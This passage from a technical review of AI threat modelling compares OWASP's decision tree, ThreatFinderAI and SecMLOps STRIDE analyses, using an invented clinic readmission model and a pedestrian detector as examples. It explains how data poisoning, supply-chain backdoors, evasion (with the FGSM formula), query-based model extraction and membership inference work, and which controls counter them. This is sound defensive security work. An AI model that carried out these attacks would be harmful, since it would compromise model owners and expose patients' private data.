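Model theft therefore appears three times. In the clinic example, an attacker can steal the model by sending the 41 queries, copying it from the prediction service's server, or taking it from the registry. According to an early version of the OWASP guide, the three have similar impacts but need different controls. For example, rounding the probabilities hinders only the attack by queries.

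Development is a separate category partly because of the data it uses. The training job needs real patient records, and OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* calls for extending data protection from the live system to the development environment.

The AI security matrix combines the point of attack with the asset and the kind of harm. These are its AI-specific rows, except for one on malicious code in a model's output:

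| Asset and harm | Point of attack | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour, integrity | Use of the model | Evasion, direct and indirect prompt injection |
| | Running system | Runtime model poisoning |
| | Development | Data poisoning, direct model poisoning |
| | Supply chain | Supply-chain model poisoning |
| Training data, confidentiality | Use of the model | Disclosure in output, model inversion, membership inference |
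| | Development | Data leak |
| Model, confidentiality | Use of the model | Model exfiltration (extraction) |
| | Running system | Direct model leak |
| | Development | Direct model leak |
| Model behaviour, availability | Use of the model | Resource exhaustion |
| Queries, confidentiality | Running system | Input data leak |

Unlike STRIDE, the matrix separates extraction from membership inference and model inversion, because extraction harms a different asset.

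### The clinic example in the decision tree

OWASP's decision tree is closer to a questionnaire, because most of its questions don't depend on earlier answers. A team first decides whether a threat applies in theory, then whether the harm would matter. For example, OWASP says the team doesn't need to protect training data against model inversion if the data aren't sensitive.

| Question | Answer for the clinic example | Threats kept | Threats discarded |
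|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative? | No | | Direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Who trains or fine-tunes it? | The company, starting from a hub model | Data poisoning, direct model poisoning, supply-chain model poisoning | |
| Does the system add data to the model's input? | No | | Manipulation of the added data, leak of the added data |
| Who runs the model? | The company | Runtime model poisoning | |
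| Does it perform a classification task? | Yes | Evasion | |
| Are the training data sensitive? | Yes | Model inversion, membership inference, training data leak | Disclosure in output |
| Is the model intellectual property or open to evasion? | Yes | Model exfiltration, direct model leak (running system), direct model leak (development) | |
| Are the queries sensitive? | Yes | Input data leak | |
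| Does the model write text? | No | | Malicious code in the output |
| None: always applies | | Resource exhaustion | |

Of 19 threats, 13 remain. Disclosure in output drops out because the service returns a single number, which can't contain a patient's record.

Several of these answers take some thought. The prediction service in effect classifies, because the 20% threshold for follow-up care turns its probability into a yes-or-no decision, which is what an attacker would want to change. An engineer might miss this because the service itself returns only a probability.

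OWASP also tells the team to consider motive. In its example, a patient who sends a photograph for a skin diagnosis normally gains nothing from a wrong answer, but a clinic that would have to pay for follow-up care does, so evasion is a practical risk in that case.

Membership inference is a threat only if being in the training set is sensitive information. OWASP's example is a training set of criminals, where membership reveals that a person is a criminal. Membership in a training set of heart-failure patients similarly reveals a diagnosis. If the company trains on all discharged patients, membership reveals only a hospital stay, but many patients would want that kept private too, so the team should still include the threat.

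A further question is whether the model can trigger actions. If the service booked follow-up appointments automatically, the threats would be the same but their impact would be greater, because nobody would look at a manipulated score before it took effect.

### Controls for the remaining threats

OWASP's *2. Input threats* lists controls for each attack made through the model. For the other threats, the table below uses OWASP's groupings of controls by risk and by stage. The Exchange does not include the places shown in the diagram.

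| Threat | Place in the clinic example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Flow 1, training data | Data quality control, poison-robust model, distortion of training data, development security |
| Direct model poisoning | Training job, registry | Development security |
| Supply-chain model poisoning | Flow 4 | Supply chain management, poison-robust model |
| Runtime model poisoning | Prediction service | Runtime model integrity |
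| Evasion | Flow 7 | Monitoring, rate limit, access control, anomalous input handling, obscured confidence, adversarial training |
| Model inversion, membership inference | Flows 7 and 8 | Monitoring, rate limit, access control, obscured confidence, small model, less sensitive data |
| Training data leak | Training data, flows 2 and 3 | Development security, data minimisation, short retention |
| Model exfiltration | Flows 7 and 8 | Monitoring, rate limit, access control, anomalous input handling, input series handling, watermarking |
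| Direct model leak (running system) | Flow 6, prediction service | Runtime model confidentiality, model obfuscation |
| Direct model leak (development) | Registry, flow 5 | Development security |
| Input data leak | Flow 7 | Model input confidentiality, data minimisation |
| Resource exhaustion | Prediction service | Rate limit, input validation, resource limits |

The guide is most useful where it explains when a control fails. For rate limits, OWASP advises estimating how many queries an attack needs and calculating how long the limit would delay it. An attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query per minute. At the same rate, stealing the logistic regression takes 41 minutes, and a membership inference attack on one person may need only a single query. A rate limit therefore does little against either attack in the clinic example, although it would slow a black-box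 search for evasion inputs, which OWASP estimates takes thousands of queries.

Input series handling is a better match for the theft. OWASP warns that inputs that look very uniform or cover the whole range of possible inputs may indicate exfiltration, and the 40 single-feature queries fit that description. For individual queries on tabular data, OWASP recommends measures such as Mahalanobis distance, which shows how unusual a record is given how the features normally vary together. The 40 queries would stand out on that measure too, but queries using realistic patient records would not.

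Obscured confidence means rounding the probabilities or hiding them. OWASP makes an exception for medical decision support, where users need the figure, but still recommends giving as little detail as the task allows. The company could return whole percentages, or bands such as "20 to 30%", if doctors can work with those. OWASP's list for model exfiltration omits this control, although the control's description includes exfiltration among the attacks it hinders. The control is important for a logistic regression, but readers have to find it in the general list for input threats.

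Some controls may not be worth adopting for this model. The small-model control limits how much detail a model can store about individual patients, and a logistic regression with 41 parameters already satisfies it. OWASP also lists more training data as a way to make models resilient, but this may not help against poisoning if Souly and colleagues' result carries over to models like this one.

### Buying a model instead of training one

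Suppose the company buys a finished readmission model and uses it without further training. Ingestion, the training data and the training job disappear from the diagram, which shrinks from 15 elements to eight: the clinics, the supplier, the registry, the prediction service and four flows. The tree now gives these results:

| Threat | Company trains the model | Company buys and runs it | Supplier also runs it |
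|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, direct model poisoning | Company | Supplier | Supplier |
| Supply-chain model poisoning | Company | Company | Company |
| Runtime model poisoning | Company | Company | Supplier |
| Evasion | Company | Company | Company |
| Model inversion, membership inference, training data leak | Company | Supplier | Supplier |
| Model theft (three threats) | Company | Discarded | Discarded |
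| Input data leak | Company | Company | Both |
| Resource exhaustion | Company | Company | Both |

If the company runs the bought model itself, only five of the 13 threats remain on its list. The model is also no longer trained on the company's own patient data, which improves privacy. If the supplier also runs the model, the list is even shorter, but the patient data in every query leave the company in readable form. OWASP suggests asking such a supplier how long it keeps data, what it logs, whether it trains on the queries and where the model runs.

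Supply-chain model poisoning stays on the company's list because, according to the early version of the guide, the maker may take the blame but the buyer still suffers the manipulated behaviour. OWASP's main remedy is to choose a trustworthy supplier and verify that the model is authentic. Verification proves that the file came from the supplier, but a supplier who unknowingly trained on poisoned records will deliver an authentic model with a backdoor.

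The buyer can test the model on its own past patients. This would expose a model that is generally poor, but probably not a backdoor triggered by an odd combination of billing codes. OWASP mentions countermeasures that a buyer can apply after training, but these require expertise and access to the model's parameters. It also concedes that suppliers are typically not very open about their security. If the buyer can't get enough assurance, it can accept the risk, choose another supplier or add its own protection. In the clinic example, that protection could be a nurse who reviews low scores for patients with several recent admissions.

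The privacy threats are less clearly the supplier's responsibility than the table suggests. A clinic could use flows 7 and 8 to find out whether someone was among the supplier's patients. Only the supplier can change the training, but the company that runs the prediction service controls the rounding, the query limits and the logs, so the contract should specify who sets them.

The tree excludes model theft because its question about theft covers only companies that train or fine-tune their own model. On OWASP's page on input threats, exfiltration applies whenever the model is intellectual property or open to evasion, unless it is publicly available, regardless of who trained it. This second rule makes more sense for the clinic example, because a clinic that copies the model can use the copy to prepare evasion attacks against the company, whether the company bought the model or trained it.

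### When an answer is wrong

The Exchange names all five attacks, so it gets the top grade for each. But a team that relies on the decision tree sees only the threats that its own answers don't rule out.

| Attack | Grade | Answers that remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Named | "The supplier trains the model" |
| Model theft | Named | "The supplier trains the model", or "It is neither intellectual property nor open to evasion" |
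| Membership inference | Named | "The supplier trains the model", "The data aren't sensitive" or "Membership isn't sensitive" |
| Evasion | Named | "It isn't a classification task" |
| Model inversion | Named | "The supplier trains the model" or "The data aren't sensitive" |

One wrong answer about who trains the model can remove four of the five attacks, leaving only evasion. Someone in the purchasing department who knows that the model comes from a public hub might answer that the supplier trains it, overlooking the company's own training job. The opposite mistake is easier to make. An engineer who answers "we do" is right about the training job but omits the threat of a poisoned hub model, because the tree treats the supplier and the company as alternatives.

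For mixed cases, OWASP advises elsewhere in the guide that responsibilities be recorded for each component instead of giving the whole product one label. Going through the tree once for the hub model and once for the finished model would keep both sets of threats. OWASP also sensibly recommends threat modelling across teams, with all the engineers represented, and repeating the risk assessment as things change. The tree has no "don't know" option and no question that would reveal a wrong answer to another question. OWASP's AI assistant, Threat Advisor, interviews the user about the system, but it still depends on the user knowing the answers.

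A mistake on one question can also affect another. If the engineer wrongly decides that the service doesn't classify, they will rule out evasion, and also model theft if the company doesn't regard 41 numbers as valuable property.

A team that followed only the tree could discard a relevant threat even if it answered the questions correctly. The question about theft covers intellectual property and evasion but not the privacy of the training data. Yet OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* explains that someone who steals the model can use it for every input attack that extracts data, without the rate limits and monitoring that protect the original. This is the privacy risk at the registry that ATLAS leaves out.

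The rules have changed over time. In the early version, OWASP told readers to ignore evasion and model inversion if their model was generative. The current tree applies the evasion question to both predictive and generative models. A team using a language model to detect fraud would therefore have dropped evasion under the early rules, whereas OWASP now tells it to consider that threat. OWASP has also softened the wording, replacing most of the instructions to "ignore" with "consider". It is sensible to keep discarded threats in the threat model, each with the answer that removed it and the name of the person who gave that answer. When the company changes supplier or starts training on new data, someone can then see which threats to bring back.

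### What a diagram adds

The tree treats the clinic example as a single system, so the team learns that data poisoning applies but not where. With the diagram, the team can see that poisoned records would enter through flow 1 and that a check for them belongs in ingestion, before they reach the training data.

The diagram also shows that flows 1 and 7 both start at the clinics. The tree covers the source of the training data and the use of the model in separate questions. OWASP does mention attacks that combine poisoning with a later input, but the tree has no question about whether one party can carry out both steps.

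A diagram can also expose wrong answers. If someone says that the company alone trains the model, an arrow from the hub calls that into question. OWASP recommends a similar first pass, in which the team draws the flow of data, instructions and actions, lists the models and data at each step, and names an owner or supplier for each. The team can then answer most of the tree's questions from the drawing.

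## ThreatFinderAI: a modelling tool built around AI assets

ThreatFinderAI is a free web tool from the University of Zurich. The designer draws the system with symbols for AI assets, such as a training dataset or a trained model, and the tool looks up the threats its library links to each asset. OWASP's decision tree also lists threats, but the team has to place them on a diagram itself.

Mauri and Damiani (2022) started from assets before the Zurich group did. In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, they go through the assets that a machine-learning project creates and uses, ask how each could fail, and match the failures to STRIDE's categories. Sharif's bachelor's thesis at Zurich, *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* (2023), criticises this matching as slow and error-prone because people do it by hand. Sharif built the first version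 of the tool, ThreatFinder, to automate the matching. In 2024 von der Assen and colleagues, Sharif among them, added more catalogues, countermeasures and loss estimates, and renamed the tool ThreatFinderAI.

### The seven steps

1. Objectives: the user describes the system's purpose and picks a key asset and the security property that matters most for it. For the clinic example, these could be "data" and "confidentiality".
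2. Architecture: the user draws the system in diagrams.net, a free drawing program built into the tool. Besides ordinary arrows and trust boundaries, the user has 72 symbols for AI assets. Von der Assen and colleagues advise drawing the data collection even when somebody else trained the model, because an attacker could have interfered there too.
3. Assets: the tool reads the symbols from the diagram and lists the assets.
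4. Threats: the tool looks up each asset in its library.
5. Analysis: the user filters the results by asset, impact or life-cycle stage (such as training or use) and adds the relevant threats to the threat model. The tool highlights those that concern the key asset or property.
6. Countermeasures: the tool looks up controls that suit the threat's life-cycle stage and type of asset, such as monitoring for a model in use.
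7. Impact: the user estimates how often each remaining risk will occur and what it will cost, and the tool simulates the losses.

A team that only wants a secure design can stop after the sixth step. Up to that point, the diagram stays in the user's browser, which is a sensible precaution for a document that lists a system's weaknesses.

### The threat library

The library draws on three catalogues: the OWASP AI Exchange, MITRE ATLAS and *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*, a 2020 report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The assets also come from the ENISA report. Sharif lists them in six categories: 10 kinds of data, 11 model assets, 8 actors, 13 processes, 16 tools and environments, and 14 "artefacts", such as access control lists.

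In Sharif's version, the tool looks up the category of each asset on the diagram and returns every threat that affects that category, so all ten kinds of data produce the same list. ThreatFinderAI can also use the life-cycle stage in the lookup. Neither version, as described, uses the arrows or trust boundaries, so unlike the pytm rule, the tool can't trace patient records from the training data to the answers in flow 8.

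The choice of category affects which threats a designer sees. For example, the data poisoning entry that Sharif prints lists the affected assets as processes, tools and environments, and models, but not data. A designer who marked only the training data store would not see data poisoning among the threats from ENISA.

### The clinic example

Ten symbols cover the clinic diagram. The clinics use two, as data providers and model users, and the hub uses one, as a model provider. Ingestion uses two, for data ingestion and data labelling. The training data, the training job and the trained model in the registry use one each, and the prediction service uses two, for the model and its deployment.

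The clinics have two symbols in the diagram, so a reader can see their double role, but the tool infers nothing from it.

| Attack | Assets in the clinic example | Basis for the link | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Ingestion, labelling, training job, trained model | Sharif's printed entry | Named |
| Model theft | Trained model in the registry, model in the prediction service | The nature of the attack | Named |
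| Membership inference | Training data, trained model | Von der Assen and colleagues' example of an inference attack on "the data or the model" | Named |
| Evasion | Model in the prediction service | The nature of the attack | Named |
| Model inversion | Training data, trained model | The same example, read broadly | Named |

The grades are based on the source catalogues, the AI Exchange and ATLAS, which both list all five attacks. They are provisional because the tool may not include every entry from either catalogue. The links for model theft and evasion are judgements about where those attacks belong and were not copied from the library.

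None of ThreatFinderAI's ten kinds of data is a query or an answer. The designer can label a general data symbol "queries" or "answers", but has to think of doing so. The omission matters because flows 7 and 8, which carry the queries and answers, are where a clinic would carry out evasion, extraction and membership inference.

The countermeasure lookup has a similar weakness. A clinic carries out membership inference while the model is in use, so a search by life-cycle stage will mostly return controls such as monitoring. The team should also search the training stage, because differential privacy is applied there.

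### The experiment with seven participants

Sharif tested the first version on AISym4MED, a platform then under development for sharing health data and training models on it. Two experts in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science had already made a threat model of the platform. They compiled a list of 44 threats by hand from industry reports and research papers, with some threats repeated for different components.

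Seven participants received a finished diagram of the platform, a description of its parts, written instructions and a video tutorial. They had to place AI asset symbols over the platform's components, choose the security properties to protect, and upload the diagram to get a list of threats. A participant succeeded if the list included all 44 of the experts' threats. Participants also rated the tool on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

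| Participant's degree | Usability score | Found all 44 threats | Threats on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science (master's) | 55 | Yes | 1,668 |
| Data science (master's) | 70 | Yes | 901 |
| Software systems (bachelor's) | 85 | Yes | 296 |
| Software systems (bachelor's) | 52.5 | No | Not reported |
| Information systems (bachelor's) | 52.5 | No | Not reported |
| Pharmacy (master's) | 75 | Yes | 1,232 |
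| Law (master's) | 45 | No | Not reported |

Four of the seven succeeded, including a pharmacist with little knowledge of AI. But the shortest successful list had 252 more entries than the experts' list, and the longest had 1,624 more. The library has only 96 distinct threats, so most of these entries must repeat the same threats for different assets. The participant with 1,668 entries had used every available asset. If they used each of the 72 assets once, the average is about 23 threats per asset. At that rate, the ten symbols in the clinic example would produce roughly 230 entries, compared with 54 STRIDE prompts in Threat Dragon.

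Von der Assen and colleagues describe the same experiment in their 2024 paper and give the same degrees and usability scores for the participants. They omit the lengths of the threat lists and say only that users still have to discard less relevant threats. They also report that no participant indicated knowledge of cybersecurity, whereas Sharif writes that the third participant had professional experience in IT security. That participant produced the shortest successful list and gave the highest usability score. The evidence that people without security training can use the tool therefore comes from the other three who succeeded, whose lists were at least three times as long.

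The average usability score was 62.14, which Sharif grades as a D. Sharif argues that the true figure is higher, because some participants gave inconsistent answers or lacked the background of the intended users. Sharif may be right, but excluding low scores after seeing them would raise the average for almost any tool.

More seriously, the experiment hardly tested whether participants understood the system. Sharif acknowledges that an asset's position on the diagram "plays no role", because the tool looks up threats by category. Anyone who placed one asset from each of the six categories anywhere on the diagram, and didn't filter the results, would have seen the whole library, which already contained all 44 of the experts' threats. The library's 96 entries alone would have met the standard for success, in a list a third as long as the best participant's.

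The three failures fit this explanation. One participant left confidentiality out of the filter, one placed no actors, and one used only three of the six categories. Several participants weren't sure how many assets to place on each component, and four wanted more context, such as how assets relate to threats. Sharif had withheld that information because participants could have used it to exploit the shortcut.

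The benchmark also limits the result. The experts' list includes data poisoning, a membership attack, an inference attack on the model database and the theft of models from the infrastructure, but not evasion or copying a model through its answers. A participant could therefore match the experts perfectly without finding these two threats, both important in the clinic example.

Sharif built the tool, chose the participants and answered questions from two of them during the task. The experts who wrote the benchmark also assessed the participants' threat models. These overlapping roles could have unintentionally biased the results, and the experiment had no comparison group. A fairer test would give a second group the same library as a plain list, then have outside experts count how many relevant threats each group kept and how many irrelevant ones it discarded. It would also have participants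 draw a system from scratch, as Sharif intended the tool's users to do.

### The law firm and its estimated losses

Von der Assen and colleagues also tried the later steps in a case study at a law firm. The firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters from customer records and case files. An architect drew the planned system and chose the AI Exchange as the catalogue because they were familiar with other OWASP projects.

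The tool found ten assets. Filtering for data confidentiality left four, and the architect concentrated on the customer information. The tool suggested six threats to it. Three concerned development and didn't apply because the firm wouldn't train a model on its customers' data. The other three were leaks through the prompt, sensitive data in the output, and theft from the existing customer database. The firm already knew about the last one, so it looked for controls for the first two. It chose to remove personal details from prompts, log inputs and outputs, and have someone review each letter.

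Filtering reduced the list to a manageable size here, but the same filters could hide relevant threats in the clinic example. A filter for data assets would hide the trained model in the registry, even though the model also contains information about patients, and a filter for confidentiality would hide evasion. The team should review the threats a second time with the model as the key asset and integrity as the key property.

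For the last step, the firm estimated ranges for the number of incidents in ten years and the loss from each, and stated its confidence in these ranges. The tool modelled the losses with a log-normal distribution, which allows for a few very expensive incidents, and the number of incidents with a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events. It then ran 100,000 simulations. "Expected" in the table is the median result, and one simulation in five gave a loss above the "pessimistic" figure. All amounts are in Swiss francs.

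| Risk | Incidents in ten years | Loss per incident | Highest number × highest loss | Expected total | Pessimistic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 200,000 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Customer losses | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 2,500,000 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 300,000 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

These results don't seem to follow from the estimates. The firm was 95% confident that it would face at most one legal dispute, and 95% confident that a dispute would cost no more than 300,000 francs. The total should exceed 300,000 francs in at most about 10% of simulations (5% for a second dispute and 5% for a more expensive one). But 20% exceeded 582,141 francs, so the simulation probably drew more disputes than the firm had estimated. Von der Assen and colleagues call the results annualised although the estimates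 cover ten years, which would make the discrepancy even larger.

They acknowledge that nobody can prove such estimates correct, because there is so little data on AI risks. But a simulation should at least agree with the figures the user enters. Until someone explains the difference, a team should check the tool's totals against a simple multiplication, as in the table, before showing them to management.

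### Later work and maintenance

The group's newest publications move towards language models. In the 2024 demonstration paper *ThreatFinderAI*, von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues apply the tool to an invented customer-service assistant, inspired by a system that the telecommunications company Swisscom was trying out. They walk through all the steps but report no user tests.

*Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach* (Wäspi, 2025), a master's thesis from the same group, adds a language model to ThreatFinderAI. The model receives a data flow diagram and relevant passages from the threat catalogues. It identifies possible threats in one stage and validates threats in another. Wäspi evaluated the prototype through interviews and concluded that the approach can be valuable. If the validation stage works well, it could remove many of the surplus threats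 that made the lists in Sharif's experiment so long.

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) also argue for an asset-centred approach in *Threat Modeling for AI*, because AI is changing from standalone applications into agents that make decisions and act through other software.

The library is built on a report that ENISA published on 15 December 2020, before MITRE launched the ATLAS website. ThreatFinderAI stores each catalogue as a data file, so new entries in ATLAS or the AI Exchange appear in the tool only when someone updates its copy. The library's age matters little for the five attacks, which researchers had described by 2017, before any of the three catalogues existed. It is a bigger problem for flow 4, because ATLAS has since added detail on what can go wrong with a downloaded model.

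It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the tool. *ThreatFinder.AI* (Sharif and von der Assen, 2024), the group's catalogue entry for the software, dates it to 1 February 2024. Von der Assen and colleagues presented their paper in London that September, and Wäspi submitted the thesis in March 2025. The 2023 thesis, the catalogue entry and the 2024 papers give different addresses for the source code. A team wanting to use ThreatFinderAI should find the most recently changed copy and check its threat files against the current catalogues.

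## How teams apply threat modelling: two assessed systems and surveys of practitioners

The seven people who tested ThreatFinder worked from a finished diagram, and the experiment ended with a list of threats. In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) run a STRIDE analysis of one system, but they also choose defences and measure how well some of them work.

Zhang and colleagues apply their method, SecMLOps, to VLPD, a research model that finds pedestrians in street images for uses such as self-driving cars. SecMLOps builds security into every stage from planning to monitoring. They describe sessions between people in named roles but identify no company or participants, so the account may be partly an illustration of how the method should work. It is therefore weak evidence about how real teams behave, but it does let readers compare a team's ratings with test results.

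### The diagram and its 96 ratings

The diagram is structured similarly to the clinic example and has 16 elements, one more than that example. One external entity supplies images and another supplies pretrained models. Four processes extract features from the images, generate labels, train the detector and run it. The remaining elements are seven data flows and three data stores.

The security engineer led the sessions. The solution architect, who designs the overall system, mapped its components, and the data scientist looked for weaknesses specific to machine learning. For each threat, the security engineer used known attack patterns to rate its likelihood, the architect judged its impact on the system, and the engineer who runs the models estimated its effect on operations.

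They rated every element against all six STRIDE categories. The usual convention would have given 58 prompts instead of 96, because it skips combinations such as elevation of privilege on a data flow. These are the likelihood ratings (H for high, M for medium, L for low), with identical rows combined:

| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
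|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of images | H | H | L | L | M | L |
| Source of pretrained models | M | M | L | L | L | L |
| Feature extraction, label generation | L | M | L | M | M | M |
| Training | L | M | M | M | M | M |
| Deployed detector | L | M | M | M | H | M |
| Flow that brings in images | H | H | L | L | H | L |
| Five other flows | L | M | L | L | M | L |
| Seventh flow | L | M | L | M | M | L |
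| Three stores | L | M | M | M | L | L |

Of the 96 ratings, six are high, 42 are medium and 48 are low. Four of the high ratings concern false images entering the system, and the other two concern denial of service. The five flows with identical rows suggest that the team mostly rated elements by type, much as the STRIDE convention does, without considering what each flow carries.

The same source supplies images for training and for use, so each of its two high ratings has to cover both poisoning and evasion. These attacks need different defences, and the clinic diagram separates them with different flows for training records and queries. The ratings also don't quite match the written analysis. Zhang and colleagues write that the deployed detector faces a high risk from adversarial examples, but its only high rating is for denial of service.

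A second scale, shown by colour, rates impact. Low means minor disruption, medium means worse performance or damaged data, and high means consequences such as injury, large financial loss or serious damage to reputation. None of the definitions mentions harm to the people in the training data. Zhang and colleagues accordingly treat exposure of the street images as a low risk with minimal effect on how the system functions, although they note that it could affect pedestrians' privacy. A clinic using this scale could easily rate the impact of membership inference as low, since an attacker can learn which patients had heart failure without disrupting the prediction service.

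### STRIDE's contribution and the data scientist's

The STRIDE analysis includes four of the five attacks. It puts poisoned data, adversarial examples and pretrained models with backdoors under spoofing, and model theft and membership inference under information disclosure. Membership inference is mentioned in part of one sentence. The analysis omits model inversion, although Zhang and colleagues mention it in their general description of the method.

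STRIDE may not deserve credit for all four attacks, because finding weaknesses specific to machine learning was the data scientist's job in these sessions. Zhang and colleagues attribute only one finding to the data scientist individually, a demonstration that a standard evasion attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), worked on the detector. That demonstration persuaded the team to adopt adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. For the other attacks, it is impossible to tell whether a STRIDE prompt or the data scientist first suggested the idea. A second team with the same diagram and no data scientist would have made a useful comparison.

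The team chose ten controls:

- encryption
- access control
- adversarial training
- input validation
- checksums and digital signatures
- backup systems
- protection against denial of service
- multi-factor authentication
- rules for what each role may do
- logs and monitoring

Adversarial training is the only one of these defences that is specific to machine learning. A separate policy adds a few more, including query limits against model extraction and a "golden dataset" of verified clean examples (at least 10% of the training data) for detecting poisoning.

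For information disclosure, the team chose encryption and access control. Neither stops membership inference through permitted queries, an attack the team had named in a meeting. Zhang and colleagues recommend differential privacy elsewhere in their method, but it isn't among the ten controls.

### Tests of the defences

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on CityPersons, a public dataset of street scenes from 27 German cities, with 2,975 training images and 500 for validation. They used three attacks:

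- Poisoning moves the labelled centre of a pedestrian onto another object, such as a tree or a streetlight, with a probability of 10%.
- FGSM works out how each pixel affects the model's error and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases it. In symbols, the new image is the old image + ε × sign(gradient of the error).
- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that makes the model give a wrong answer, then goes slightly further.

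The defended version combined adversarial training with three other techniques: mixing patches from different training images, stopping training once performance on separate images no longer improved, and transferring what the model had learned to a second model. The results are miss rates, roughly the share of pedestrians the detector fails to find, averaged over several limits on false alarms. They cover pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and mostly visible.

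| Attack | Miss rate without defences | Miss rate with defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

These are large improvements. The team's policy requires a model to keep at least 80% of its normal performance under FGSM and DeepFool attacks of this strength. If performance means the share of pedestrians found, the undefended detector fails under FGSM, keeping about 71%, while the defended one passes with about 94%. A pass mark like this is worth copying because it gives a team something to check before each release.

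The drawbacks of the defences are less clear. In the table, they add 1.5 percentage points to the miss rate when there is no attack. In a separate comparison of training runs with slightly different settings, adversarial training of the same strength raised the miss rate from 11.3% to 16.35%. Doubling the strength raised it to 23.65%, which is higher than the undefended detector's miss rate under poisoning. The defended model also took 47 milliseconds per image instead of 39, measured on a data-centre chip that is better than the chips most cars will have.

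Much of the benefit probably comes from adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues report that combining it with early stopping sometimes worked as well as the full set of controls, or better. They tested no defence against model theft or membership inference. They compared a defended model with an undefended one, but didn't compare teams that used STRIDE with teams that didn't. Adversarial training is a standard defence that a competent data scientist might have chosen without threat modelling.

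The tests also assume a powerful attacker. FGSM and DeepFool use the model's gradients, so the attacker normally needs the model itself or a good substitute. The policy forbids direct access to the model's weights in deployment, so the evasion figures apply to an attacker who has already bypassed that restriction.

### Scoring by access in 2021

Five years earlier, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, made the attacker's access central to their assessment. They described a typical production system, based on platforms at Uber and Google, with 15 assets ranging from the raw data store to the monitoring of the finished model. They defined attackers by 11 kinds of access, such as the right to send queries, and by their knowledge of the system. For each of 21 attack techniques, they then identified the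 assets it targets and the access and knowledge it needs.

They scored the techniques with the analytic hierarchy process, which turns comparisons between pairs of items into weights. An expert compares two items at a time, such as access to data similar to the training data and access to a sensor, and rates on a nine-level scale how much harder one is for an attacker to get than the other. Suppose an expert judges the model file to be twice as hard to get as the training data, and the training data three times as hard as query access. The model file should then be six times as hard to get as query access, and the weights are 0.6 for the model file, 0.3 for the training data and 0.1 for query access.

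If the same expert called the model file and query access equally hard to get, the three answers would contradict one another. The method measures such contradictions with a consistency ratio, which would be above 0.3 in this case. Bitton and colleagues asked experts to revise their answers whenever the ratio exceeded 0.1. They averaged the weights across eight experts in machine-learning attacks and computer security and calculated each technique's severity as a weighted average of its attributes.

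The experts gave most weight to what the attacker must have and know, and less to the attack's impact and success rate. They considered the deployed model file the hardest to obtain. The highest scores went to evasion attacks that need only the model's decisions, evasion attacks prepared on a substitute model, and model extraction through queries. Poisoning scored relatively low despite its impact, because the attacker needs write access to the training data.

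Membership inference falls between extraction and poisoning in the access it requires. The shadow-model version needs the model's answers and partial information about the training data, while a white-box version needs the model itself. Under this scoring, both requirements should lower its score relative to extraction, which needs only queries and some knowledge of the task. Bitton and colleagues do not name it among either the most severe techniques or the low-scoring ones.

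Poisoning scored low here but high in the pedestrian analysis, where false images were the main worry, because the two groups assumed different levels of access. The pedestrian detector takes its images from outside, so anyone who controls that source can write to the training data. In a company that trains only on its own records, an attacker has to break in first. The clinic example resembles the pedestrian detector, because every clinic sends training records through flow 1. If the clinic system's team copied the 2021 ranking, it would put poisoning near the bottom of its list based on the assumption that an attacker has to break in, which doesn't hold for its system.

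The eight experts agreed strongly, with a score of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. They could still be wrong, since experts who have read the same papers may share the same mistakes. The scores are best read as a record of expert opinion in 2021. MITRE has since classed data poisoning as realized in ATLAS, so at least one attacker has managed it despite the need for write access.

Bitton and colleagues also built a tool that depends less on general opinion. It extends MulVAL, an open-source program that takes facts about a network, such as which machines run vulnerable software, and works out every chain of steps an attacker could follow. MulVAL could not represent machine-learning models, so it treated a change to a model's training data like a change to any other file. The researchers added the missing facts, including which model learns from which data and where each is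 stored. The extended program can trace an attack from a weakness in an ordinary server to the training data and on to the model. A team that has written "no outsider can reach the training data" can use it to check that claim.

### The access that attackers have in practice

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They recruited participants between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online communities. About half had models in production, and 15.5% worked in healthcare. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, including some about who could access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. The researchers then compared the answers with the access that published attacks require.

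| Attack | What a third party must be able to reach | Share of practitioners whose system allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and queries | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | The model and queries | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Queries | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Queries and answers | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Queries and answers | 37.3% |

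The attacks compared did not include model inversion. The percentages are shares of the whole sample, and a quarter of the participants skipped at least one of the four main access questions, so the true figures are probably higher. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let third parties send queries and see the answers but gave them no other access. That is about 44% of the participants who answered all four questions.

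Attacks that need only queries therefore have far more possible targets than attacks that need the training data or the model. This supports the 2021 experts, who scored black-box attacks highest. The pedestrian tests, by contrast, used white-box evasion, the rarest case in the table.

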